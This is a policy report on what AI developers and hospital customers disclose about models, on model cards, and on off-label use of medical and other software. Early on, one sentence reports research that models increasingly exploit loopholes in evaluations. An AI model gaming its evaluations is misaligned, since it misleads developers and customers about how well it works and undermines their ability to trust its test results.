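Developers don't tell customers everything they know, even in long reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model can do well on a question simply because the answer was in its training data, so a hospital that sees a high score on medical exam questions can't tell how much of that score would carry over to new cases.

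Customers also withhold information. The Department of War does not show its suppliers how it uses AI in classified work. But a hospital usually loses little by describing its patients to a developer and may get a better product, while a developer may lose the sale if it describes its program's failures. Lawyers have warned that the admission could also count against the developer later in court.

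Neither the developer nor the customer knows everything about a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to, so a developer's test results can mislead the developer as well as the customer. Chae and colleagues report that many open-weight models learned partly from the output of other models, and that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. Without that disclosure, a customer cannot tell which faults a model may have picked up from an earlier one.

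### How good products can disappear

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, which Americans call "lemons" when they are bad.

Suppose equal numbers of vendors sell good, fair and poor programs for sorting emergency patients. A year's use of a good program is worth $90,000 to a hospital and costs the vendor $70,000 to provide. A fair program is worth $60,000 and costs $45,000, and a poor one is worth $15,000 and costs $5,000. Hospitals know the mix but cannot tell the programs apart, so they will pay no more than the average value.

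| Programs on sale | Most a hospital will pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Good, fair and poor | ($90,000 + $60,000 + $15,000) ÷ 3 = $55,000 | Good vendors would lose $15,000 on each sale, so they leave |
| Fair and poor | ($60,000 + $15,000) ÷ 2 = $37,500 | Fair vendors would lose $7,500 on each sale, so they leave |
| Poor | $15,000 | Poor vendors stay |

A hospital would pay $80,000 for a program it knew to be good, and a vendor with a good program would sell at that price. But the vendor cannot convince the hospital that the program is good, so the sale doesn't happen.

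The market for hospital AI has grown rather than collapsed as in this example. Bad products may be too rare to cause a collapse. If only good and poor programs were on sale, the good vendors in the example would stay as long as no more than about a quarter of the programs were poor. A more worrying possibility is that hospitals overestimate the quality of what they buy. Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers know the average quality. Buyers who think most products are good will keep paying, and too many bad products will be sold. In high-stakes uses, this is probably a greater danger than market collapse, especially if the harm falls on patients and the hospital never traces it to the software.

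### Why good vendors do not simply prove it

The standard reply is that good vendors will disclose their quality voluntarily. When a good vendor publishes its test results, hospitals become willing to pay up to $90,000 for its program. Only fair and poor vendors are then silent, so hospitals will offer a silent vendor at most $37,500. That gives fair vendors a reason to publish too. In the end only poor vendors publish nothing, and hospitals can infer that a silent vendor is poor. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

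Good vendors will prove their quality only if the proof is cheap and buyers can check it. In the example, a good vendor makes at most $20,000 on a sale. If a hospital will believe only a $25,000 trial on its own patients, the vendor would lose money by paying for it. Good vendors then stay silent along with the poor ones. A single test that all hospitals accepted would be much cheaper per sale, but Epic's sepsis program did far better in some hospitals than in others, so one hospital's result may not convince another.

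Vendors can also disclose selectively. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on sellers who delay or bury bad news, or who make their products so hard to assess that buyers miss the bad news. An AI developer can publish true figures from the benchmarks on which its model did well and leave out the setting in which it did badly.

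Compulsory disclosure has had some success in other industries. According to the studies that Erlei and colleagues review, prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew diners to the better ones. Public report cards also changed what healthcare providers did, but some providers responded by becoming choosier about which patients they took. Most of this evidence concerns products that are much simpler to judge than an AI model, such as restaurants, whose kitchens an inspector can check in an afternoon.

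### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are bad. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

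Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the bad systems' error rate, but the large differences in what people earned make sense only if it was their accuracy.) Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers replaced the systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

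Half of the main groups saw only the systems' names. The other half, in the *partial disclosure* condition, also saw an accuracy score for each system, much like a published benchmark result. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones. The score's value can be calculated from the design, and the last column shows how much it helped in practice.

| Bad systems out of ten | High-scoring systems that were good | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a random high-scoring system | Extra coins per ten decisions for people who saw scores |
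|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% | 8 (could be chance) |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right by themselves. With six bad systems, the score therefore made AI a better choice than a person's own judgement, when it would otherwise have been a worse one. With nine bad systems, even a high-scoring system was less accurate than a coin toss.

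People who saw the scores earned more than people who didn't because they picked better systems, not because they handed over more decisions. With three bad systems, the gain was a little over one extra right answer in ten, which is substantial for a single imperfect score.

Without the scores, people overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates. As a result, they used AI too little when most of it was good and too much when most of it was bad. This gives some support to the worry that buyers will keep paying for bad products. It also suggests that experience alone won't correct their estimates, even when they learn straight away whether each answer was right, which hospitals often never find out.

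A separate group of 30 people faced nine bad systems with full disclosure, meaning they also saw a data-quality rating that revealed every bad system. They almost always avoided the bad ones, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a system they could see was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Even so, the group did about as well as people who saw only the accuracy score and faced only three bad systems.

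A hospital buying software has more at stake than ten cents a decision, and its purchasing committee may be more careful than the online participants, or more cautious. The experiment also kept prices fixed and made every rating accurate, so it did not test whether good sellers would leave the market or whether bad ones would hide their faults. It does suggest that one accurate number can help buyers a good deal, as long as not too many bad products can have the same number.

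### What model cards were for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a way for developers to pass on some of what they know. A card was meant to help people compare models before choosing one and judge whether a model suited a particular context. It was also meant to help people affected by a model's decisions pursue a remedy. Mitchell and her colleagues asked developers to report test results by group, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups, such as older patients.

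Some of the card's inventors later moved to Hugging Face, which adopted the idea and offers developers a template. Chae and colleagues note that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and that developers often do little with them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write. One likely reason is that a developer that puts a model online for anyone to download may not know how people will use it.

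### What the audits of model cards found

Audits of these model cards have produced figures that seem hard to reconcile. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 17.4% of cards. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) reported that 96% of the cards they inspected gave no information on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% gave none on out-of-scope uses. Chae and colleagues found safety fields in the documentation of 75.2% of models and a usage policy for 21.2%.

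| | Liang and colleagues | Kadasi and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | All 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022 | The 500 most-downloaded models for one task, in August 2024 | The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, in January 2026 |
| Method | Software searched for words that identify each section | Four people checked 39 items per card against the template | A search for safety keywords |
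| What counted | Having the section | Giving the information the template asks for | Mentioning a safety topic |

Kadasi and colleagues audited models for sentiment analysis, which means labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. They took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 such models, but the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so hardly anyone used the other 400. The 99% figure therefore fairly describes what developers upload, but it may not represent the cards that customers actually read. Liang and colleagues found that popular models had better cards, and that 39% of the top 100 had a limitations section.

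Chae and colleagues' figure of 75.2% errs in the other direction, at least for someone judging fitness. The most common topics in their search were information security, which appeared for 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which appeared for 256. Both are mainly about misuse, so a card can discuss either at length without showing whether the model reads drug doses correctly. Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety sections give only broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and don't explain how anyone tested it.

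Chae and colleagues' figure for usage policies leaves out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention that policy. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a policy to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for a study of documentation, because a customer who reads the card would not learn that the policy exists.

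These audits suggest that a customer looking at a popular model today will nearly always find a card and usually find something about safety, but will much less often find a clear statement of which jobs the model should not do.

Developers write most readily about how they built the model. In Liang and colleagues' audit, 74.3% of model cards had a section on training and only 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of the limitations sections in the top 100 models' cards, 89.2% included a disclaimer, such as that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". A hospital can learn from this that the developer doesn't want to be responsible for medical use, but not whether the developer tested the model for that use or what went wrong.

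Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read ten cards more closely. All ten covered the quality of the training or testing, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Four of the five cards that earlier studies had praised advised users on how to reduce risks, but none of the five from models trending on Hugging Face did. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these patterns are, although the contrast fits the larger audits.

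### How far to trust what a card does contain

Most of the model cards that Kadasi and colleagues studied did not identify the data behind their scores, so the researchers tested the models on other data and compared the results. They report that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance. That claim is too strong, because a model can score lower on different data without its developer having exaggerated anything.

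Their results do show that a published score can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a new setting. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The scores on the cards averaged 0.74, but the 500 models averaged 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers had labelled by hand. The labellers often disagreed, so even a very good model could not have scored close to 1, but their disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

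The researchers could not tell from the documentation what the outputs of 23% of the models meant. A model might return "label 0", for example, with no indication of whether 0 meant positive or negative. A customer would have to experiment to find out.

In the unravelling argument, buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad product. Kadasi and colleagues' data suggest that this sign would be unreliable on Hugging Face. The correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed was mostly between 0.15 and 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some well-documented models did badly and some poorly documented ones did well. Many developers who leave a section blank probably just didn't make the effort to fill it in, which makes it hard for buyers to tell which developers are hiding something.

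### How open the biggest developers are

Wan and colleagues' index scores large companies on 100 indicators of openness, which cover how a model is made, the model itself and what happens after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, even though large companies have more staff to write documentation and more customers asking for it. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

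The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing only companies scored in both years removes the effect of the additions. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators may explain part of these losses, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used, but in 2025 it did not.

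The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions. If so, voluntary disclosure works better where buyers are well informed. But three companies are not much evidence, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored far lower. It landed in the middle with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues think companies in the middle want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one.

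The index scores companies on whether they disclose information, not on what the information shows. Its indicators cover tests of capabilities and risks, prohibited uses and the largest government contracts. None covers how well the model does a particular high-stakes job, so a company could score 100 without publishing any results on sorting emergency patients. Wan and colleagues also found that companies publish many evaluations but often explain their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the evaluations.

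### Intended-use statements in radiology

Radiology products ought to have much better documents, because each has a fairly narrow purpose that EU law requires the maker to state. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) collected the statements of purpose for 139 AI products on sale in Europe in 2022 and checked each for six items drawn from international standards: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the users, the setting and how the product works.

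Only seven statements contained all six, and 78 contained three or fewer. Most identified the body part (115) and described how the product works (116). Just 29 specified the patient population, and 24 the setting. Of the 18 statements for triage products, which put urgent scans at the front of the queue, only two specified which patients the product was for.

A statement that omits the patient population leaves a serious gap, because the share of correct alarms depends heavily on which patients the tool screens. The omission also makes the maker's instructions hard for a hospital to follow. If the statement doesn't mention children, a hospital can't tell whether the maker tested the product on children and found nothing worth mentioning, or never considered them. The hospital may be using the product off-label without knowing it.

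The statements are four years old, and most of the products were approved under an older EU directive. Of the 32 approved under the stricter regulation that replaced it, ten (31%) named the patients, compared with 19 (18%) of the other 107. Makers may give more detail in their full instructions for use, but the makers of 46 other products never answered the researchers' request for a statement, and theirs may be no better.

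Fifty-six of the statements included a disclaimer, and the researchers thought 13 of these disclaimers contradicted the maker's claims about the product. According to its statement, one tool for chest scans helps the user "confirm the absence or presence of lesions", yet it "does not directly generate any diagnosis or potential findings". If the tool's output about lesions is not a finding, a radiologist would struggle to say what the tool is for.

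Such wording may be careless or deliberately ambiguous. Britain's medicines regulator has called vague statements of purpose a "common issue" and published guidance on writing better ones.

### Whether reading a card changes a decision

No published study seems to have shown that reading a model card changed anyone's decision to deploy a model. Liang and colleagues came closest. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes writing a detailed card for each. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

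Liang and colleagues added the model cards in two batches. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%, while the controls did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the controls. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the weeks after the smaller batch would have included the same holiday.

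Downloads are also a poor measure of how well a card works. Someone who downloads a model may never use it. And a good card should reduce downloads by discouraging some users, such as a clinic that learns the model has never been tested on patients like its own.

Other studies have looked at popularity without changing the cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues analysed 66,909 models in *Learning From the Best* (2026) and found that popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and how much a model's documents covered safety and governance. The two results are compatible, because Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 models, all of them popular, and counted safety terms rather than measuring length. A long card may attract users, or a developer with many users may put more work into the card.

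There is better evidence that cards can help people understand a model. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues gave 20 analysts who were not AI experts a card that let them try out the model as they read. The card helped the analysts understand how the model behaved and what this meant for their work, and they thought such cards could be useful in their organisations' decisions. The study does not show whether any organisation would have decided differently.

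This lack of evidence has now affected US policy. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool since January 2025. These include its intended use and patients, its known limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. In a February letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this set of information, called a model card, to a nutrition label.

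In October, the health technology office ONC completed a rule that drops the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce burdens and support innovation. The law firm Reed Smith reports that when ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as well as the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC removed only 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, after proposing to remove 34, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it kept its plan to drop this requirement.

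ONC has a point about the evidence, but the requirement had been in force for less than two years, a short time to find out whether it helped. Published figures also give outsiders something to check, whether or not clinicians use the cards. Researchers at Michigan could show that Epic's sepsis program fell short of its stated performance only because Epic had stated it. Once the rule takes effect around the turn of the year, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask the vendor for it, and a small rural hospital is in a weak position to insist.

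## Medical devices used beyond their stated purpose

Even a hospital that has read a complete and accurate label may use the product for something else. US law lets doctors use a medical device off-label but forbids its maker to promote it for such a use. The customer therefore already decides whether a device is fit for an individual patient. The results of off-label use help show what happens when customers go beyond a developer's stated purpose, though much of the evidence concerns drugs and ordinary devices rather than AI.

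### What doctors may do and makers may not

In 1997, Congress added a provision to the device law stating that the law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" on a patient "for any condition or disease" (United States Code, *Practice of medicine*, 2024). The same provision keeps the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

This provision restrains the FDA but not the maker. A developer can still set limits in its contract or build them into the software. For example, a program meant for adults could reject a scan if the file lists the patient's age as 12. A drug company can't control the use of its pills this way. The provision also protects a practitioner who is treating a patient, but it is less clear whether it would protect a hospital that ran a program over every patient's record for an untested purpose.

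In *Public Health Interests and First Amendment Considerations Related to Manufacturer Communications* (2017), the FDA explained that it reviews each use of a product separately because evidence that the product works for one use does not guarantee that it works for another, and because punishing a company afterwards does not undo the harm. After about 100 people died from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies show that their drugs were safe. After defects in heart pacemakers led to 34 recalls covering 23,000 units, it passed a similar law for devices in 1976.

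The ban on promotion also gives companies a reason to pay for research. If a firm could get its scan-reading program cleared for adults and then advertise it for children, it would have little reason to pay for a study of children. The FDA doubts that anyone else would have both the motive and the money to fund one.

Doctors have more freedom because some patients have no better option. Their illness may have no approved treatment, the approved ones may have failed, or researchers may never have studied patients like them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, more than half of drug use in cancer care is off-label. The FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, but it expects doctors who use a product off-label to know it well, rely on sound evidence and keep records of the results.

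The maker may know more than anyone about how its product performs in an unapproved use, but if it talks about that use, the FDA can treat this as evidence that it is selling the product for that purpose. *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), an FDA guidance, was meant to make sharing such information easier. It would let firms send doctors published articles and clinical guidelines about an unapproved use, as long as they included what doctors need to judge the weaknesses of the evidence. The FDA marked the guidance as not for current implementation until the White House budget office had ruled on its information-collection provisions, and it was still marked that way in March 2026.

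### When doctors went beyond the label

Doctors sometimes adopt a new use for a device before the regulator approves it. *Energy-Based Medical Devices in Plastic Surgery* (Gomez, Abdulwadood and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the filler Radiesse. It was first approved for building up bone, but doctors commonly injected it for cosmetic purposes. In 2006 the FDA approved it for facial wrinkles and for a condition in which the face loses fat.

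Doctors have also been wrong about off-label uses. The FDA cites research listing off-label prescriptions that did harm or little good, including the antidepressant paroxetine for depressed children, antipsychotics for elderly people with dementia, and the heart drug nesiritide for patients with stable heart failure. The agency adds that doctors can widely accept an unapproved use that is unsafe or ineffective. Congress was concerned about relying on medical opinion when it tightened drug law in 1962, and the Supreme Court later summarized its concern that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

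Anyone can build a case for or against off-label use by picking examples like these. A use tends to become well known when patients come to harm or when a company later gets the FDA to approve it. If a doctor uses a device off-label and it makes no difference to the patient, probably nobody writes about it. Famous cases can show what is possible, but they aren't a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often doctors are right.

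A study of 46,000 patients, which the FDA also cites, is more informative, at least about drugs. Patients had more adverse reactions when doctors prescribed off-label, and more still when the use lacked strong evidence, such as a randomised trial. Part of the difference may arise because doctors often go off-label after approved drugs have failed, when patients may already be sicker. Still, the study suggests that the evidence for a use matters a good deal, as well as whether the use is on the label.

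Doctors can also have money at stake. Gomez and colleagues looked at 200 websites of US clinics that offered one of two cosmetic devices, a laser and a machine that heats the skin with helium plasma. About half the sites advertised at least one use that the FDA had not cleared. (The paper gives the figure as 103, but its breakdown shows that 103 sites made no such claim and 97 did.) The researchers counted every departure from the label, including small ones such as advertising treatment for burn scars when the label says acne scars, so some of these claims may be harmless.

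The FDA had cleared the helium device for resurfacing the face only in people with lighter skin types but, more worryingly, just nine sites mentioned any such limit. The FDA told two doctors in 2000 that the ban on promoting unapproved uses applied to them as well. A clinic that sells a treatment has much the same conflict of interest as the company that sells the machine, which weakens the idea that the customer's judgement is a neutral check on the developer's.

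### A stroke tool that doctors may have taken for a diagnosis

Some doctors may depart from the label without realising it. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), an FDA letter to health care providers, discusses programs that look for a blocked large artery in the brain, a common cause of stroke. Many of these programs use AI. They move suspicious scans up the queue so that a specialist reads them sooner, and the specialist still reads the others in the usual order. The FDA said that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know the programs were meant only to prioritise scans. If doctors relied on one for a diagnosis, they could miss a stroke, and the patient could die.

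Suppose 1,000 patients have scans, 100 of them have a blockage, and the program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the blockages and 90 of the 900 other scans. Of the 820 scans it doesn't flag, 10 show a blockage.

When doctors use the program as intended, those ten patients wait their ordinary turn and a specialist reads their scans. But if doctors take the lack of a flag as an all-clear, they may send those patients home or leave them waiting for hours without treatment, even though the program is just as accurate. A doctor who treats an unflagged scan as clear will be right 81 times out of 82, so experience alone may not correct the habit.

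The letter also warned that a program may be designed to check only some of the brain's arteries. Its published sensitivity does not apply to blockages in the others.

The FDA did not say how many doctors had misunderstood the programs or how many patients had been harmed. Its July 2023 update to the letter added a study of how the programs perform in practice but left the recommendations unchanged. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do their best for a patient under severe time pressure. If so, reminding them what the label says will have a limited effect. The radiology and medical physics societies behind *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* want users to learn each tool's cleared use from its FDA labelling, but van Leeuwen and colleagues found that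 many makers' statements of purpose are too vague or incomplete for users to do so.

A hospital can also use a device in a way that its label covers but the evidence doesn't. Doctors may use heart monitors in obstetric emergencies, for example, even though makers often left pregnant women out of their tests, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out. If the statement of purpose mentions only "patients", this use is within the label, but the doctor has no more evidence for it than for many off-label uses.

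### Do off-label uses cause recalls?

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not fully support its conclusion that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls". If departures from intended use were the main danger with medical AI, that would be a strong argument for holding customers to the label.

The researchers studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. For each device, they searched US adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and sorted the problems they found using an international set of codes. A device can appear in more than one of the first three rows of this table.

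| Devices with | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A reported problem with usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| A reported problem with software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| A reported problem with output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| No report in either source | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Usage problems rank first, but only by one device. The code covers any failure to use a device as its maker expected, so it could include a technician choosing the wrong setting as well as a doctor using the device for a new purpose. Just over half of the recalled devices had no reports of any kind.

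The study also did not use the reason for each recall, so it shows that recalled devices were more likely to have a usage report, but it does not show that the usage problems led to the recalls. A report could have come after the recall, because the researchers counted any report published by the end of August 2024. Companies issue safety notices to announce corrective action, so a recall might itself have produced some of the reports.

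After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with a usage report had a recall rate 3.3 times that of devices without one. The 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a tenfold increase. They treated a factor as a risk if there was at least an 80% probability that it raised the recall rate, which is a fairly low threshold.

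In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) sorted the causes that manufacturers gave for recalls into five categories. Healthcare Dive reports that the most common causes of the 182 recall events they found were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. These results are not good evidence against the idea that users are to blame, because none of the categories was for misuse. If a doctor used a program on the wrong patients and it gave wrong answers, the recall would probably have been recorded as a diagnostic error.

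Neither study shows how many recalls came from off-label use, but both found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, 2.6% of the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 7.8% of the 218 without one. The difference shrank and became uncertain after adjustment. Even so, some problems that appear in use may result from the maker's lack of evidence, and a customer who followed the label exactly would still have encountered them.

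### Evidence, guesswork and ignorance

Statistics on "off-label use" or "usage problems" group together customers who behave very differently. For example, the FDA might clear a program to detect bleeding in adults' head scans, and some hospitals might use it on teenagers.

- *With evidence.* A children's hospital runs the program on old scans before using it. The program finds 54 of 60 bleeds, so its true sensitivity is probably somewhere between 80% and 95%. The hospital uses it only to move urgent scans up the queue, has a radiologist read every scan, and records what the program misses.
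- *Without evidence.* A general hospital assumes that a teenager's brain looks much like an adult's and starts using the program straight away.
- *Without knowing.* Night staff at a small clinic use the program on everyone, because nobody told them it was only for adults.

The children's hospital probably knows more than the developer about how the program performs on teenagers. Making the hospital keep to the label would waste that knowledge and might delay treatment for some patients. But 60 bleeds is a small number, so the hospital needs to keep checking. It could also send its results to the developer, which might then have enough evidence to apply for a wider label.

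The general hospital may be right about teenagers' brains, but it has no way of knowing. It has the same legal freedom as the children's hospital but has done none of the work that justifies that freedom. It should have to test the program or stop using it on teenagers.

At the small clinic, nobody has made a decision. Requiring the clinic to test first wouldn't help much, because the staff don't know they are doing anything unusual. An on-screen warning would help, and so would software that checks the patient's age. The developer is the obvious party to supply both.

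The FDA's letter about stroke programs mostly concerned users like those at the clinic, because the agency feared that doctors did not know what the programs were for. Ren and colleagues' usage code would cover all three hospitals in the example, if anyone reported a problem. A regulator can't use figures of that kind to decide whether to restrict off-label use, because a restriction strict enough to stop the general hospital would also stop the children's hospital.

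### Who answers for an off-label use of AI

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in Britain, mostly patients and health professionals, what ethical guidance on using AI in healthcare should contain. The respondents disagreed about a proposal that professionals should use an AI system only for the purpose it was designed for, which would rule out off-label use.

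Some respondents thought the rule would stifle innovation, and one compared off-label use of AI to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted to keep to the designed use because it was the most likely to have been evaluated. Even supporters of off-label use accepted that it was risky, and one suggested requiring ethical approval first. Smith and Ives ran the survey as a pilot and do not claim that it represents anyone beyond the respondents.

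The comparison with diabetes drugs has a weakness. A doctor who prescribes one for weight loss can weigh the patient a few months later, but a doctor who uses a scan-reading program on an untested group may never find out which scans it got wrong unless someone else reads them too. One of Smith and Ives' respondents made a related point, that AI's performance is very sensitive to changes in the data and that health professionals lack the tools to tell whether it is still safe. A doctor's own experience is therefore weaker evidence for off-label use of AI than for off-label use of many drugs, though this doesn't rule out using AI off-label.

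Whitney and colleagues compared three ways of assigning responsibility for off-label use of AI in medical imaging. They prefer that developers, health organisations, clinicians and patients or their representatives share responsibility and agree on safeguards in advance. They argue that a complete ban would deprive patients of some benefits. Their approach suits the children's hospital, which has time to plan and evidence to show the other parties. It would do less to protect a patient whose doctor, in the middle of the night, has misunderstood what a missing flag means.

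Generative AI makes a device's label harder to apply. Smith and Price accept that an open-ended conversation with a medical language model blurs the line between what the product can do and what it is for. If a scan-reading program is cleared only for adults, a doctor who uses it on a child is clearly outside the label. But a doctor who asks a medical chatbot to summarise a record, and then asks what it would prescribe, may have moved from a cleared use to an uncleared one without noticing.

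In October 2026 the FDA was collecting comments on a proposal for regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

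A doctor cannot evaluate a language model between appointments. But a maker can only evaluate the uses it has thought of, and it will reasonably object to being held responsible for a use it told customers to avoid. If it is held responsible for off-label uses, its safest course will be to build software that refuses them. That would protect patients at the small clinic, but the children's hospital would lose a use it had tested.

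## Software used against its vendor's warnings

Soldiers, police officers, judges and drivers have also relied on software in ways that its makers or their own organisations warned against. Some of these uses ended in deaths or wrongful arrests. Not all of the programs were AI, but as with medical labels, the difficulty is that people who know about a limit have to get others to respect it.

### A missile battery left running for 100 hours

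On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery meant to shoot down such missiles never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving on. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in fixed positions. The one guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours, and an error had been building up all that time:

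1. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million.
2. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to turn this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, the ones and zeros that computers use, just as one third has no exact decimal form.
3. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest. This lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, or about a third of a second over 3.6 million ticks.
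4. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer worked out the area of sky where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside it. The wrong time put this area in the wrong place.
5. The Scud was outside the area, so the computer did not track it and the battery did not fire.

GAO calculated how far the search area moved:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
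|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had the data to predict this. On 11 February its Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli measurements showing that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the error grows in proportion to running time, the limit was 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. The office did not do this calculation because it assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time.

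It corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the search area. It did not tell them how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. If the message had told crews to restart every eight hours, each battery would have been out of action for less than five minutes a day. The radar would then have been searching the right place for the Scud, though the Patriot might still have missed it.

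The office was part of the Army and was not selling the system, so a conflict of interest does not explain its vague warning. It had guessed wrong about how crews used the system. Data recorders might have corrected the guess, but US commanders had decided not to attach them to their batteries because they feared the recorders could cause a shutdown.

### Face matches that became arrests

A face-recognition program compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. Vendors and police departments commonly warn that a match is only a lead. Futurism reports that Clearview, which sells such a program to police, says on its website that it does not guarantee the program's accuracy.

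Caution is needed partly because even a low error rate produces false matches when the database is large. If a program wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, a police search of ten million photographs will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. All ten will look like the culprit, so a detective who checks a match by eye may well agree with it.

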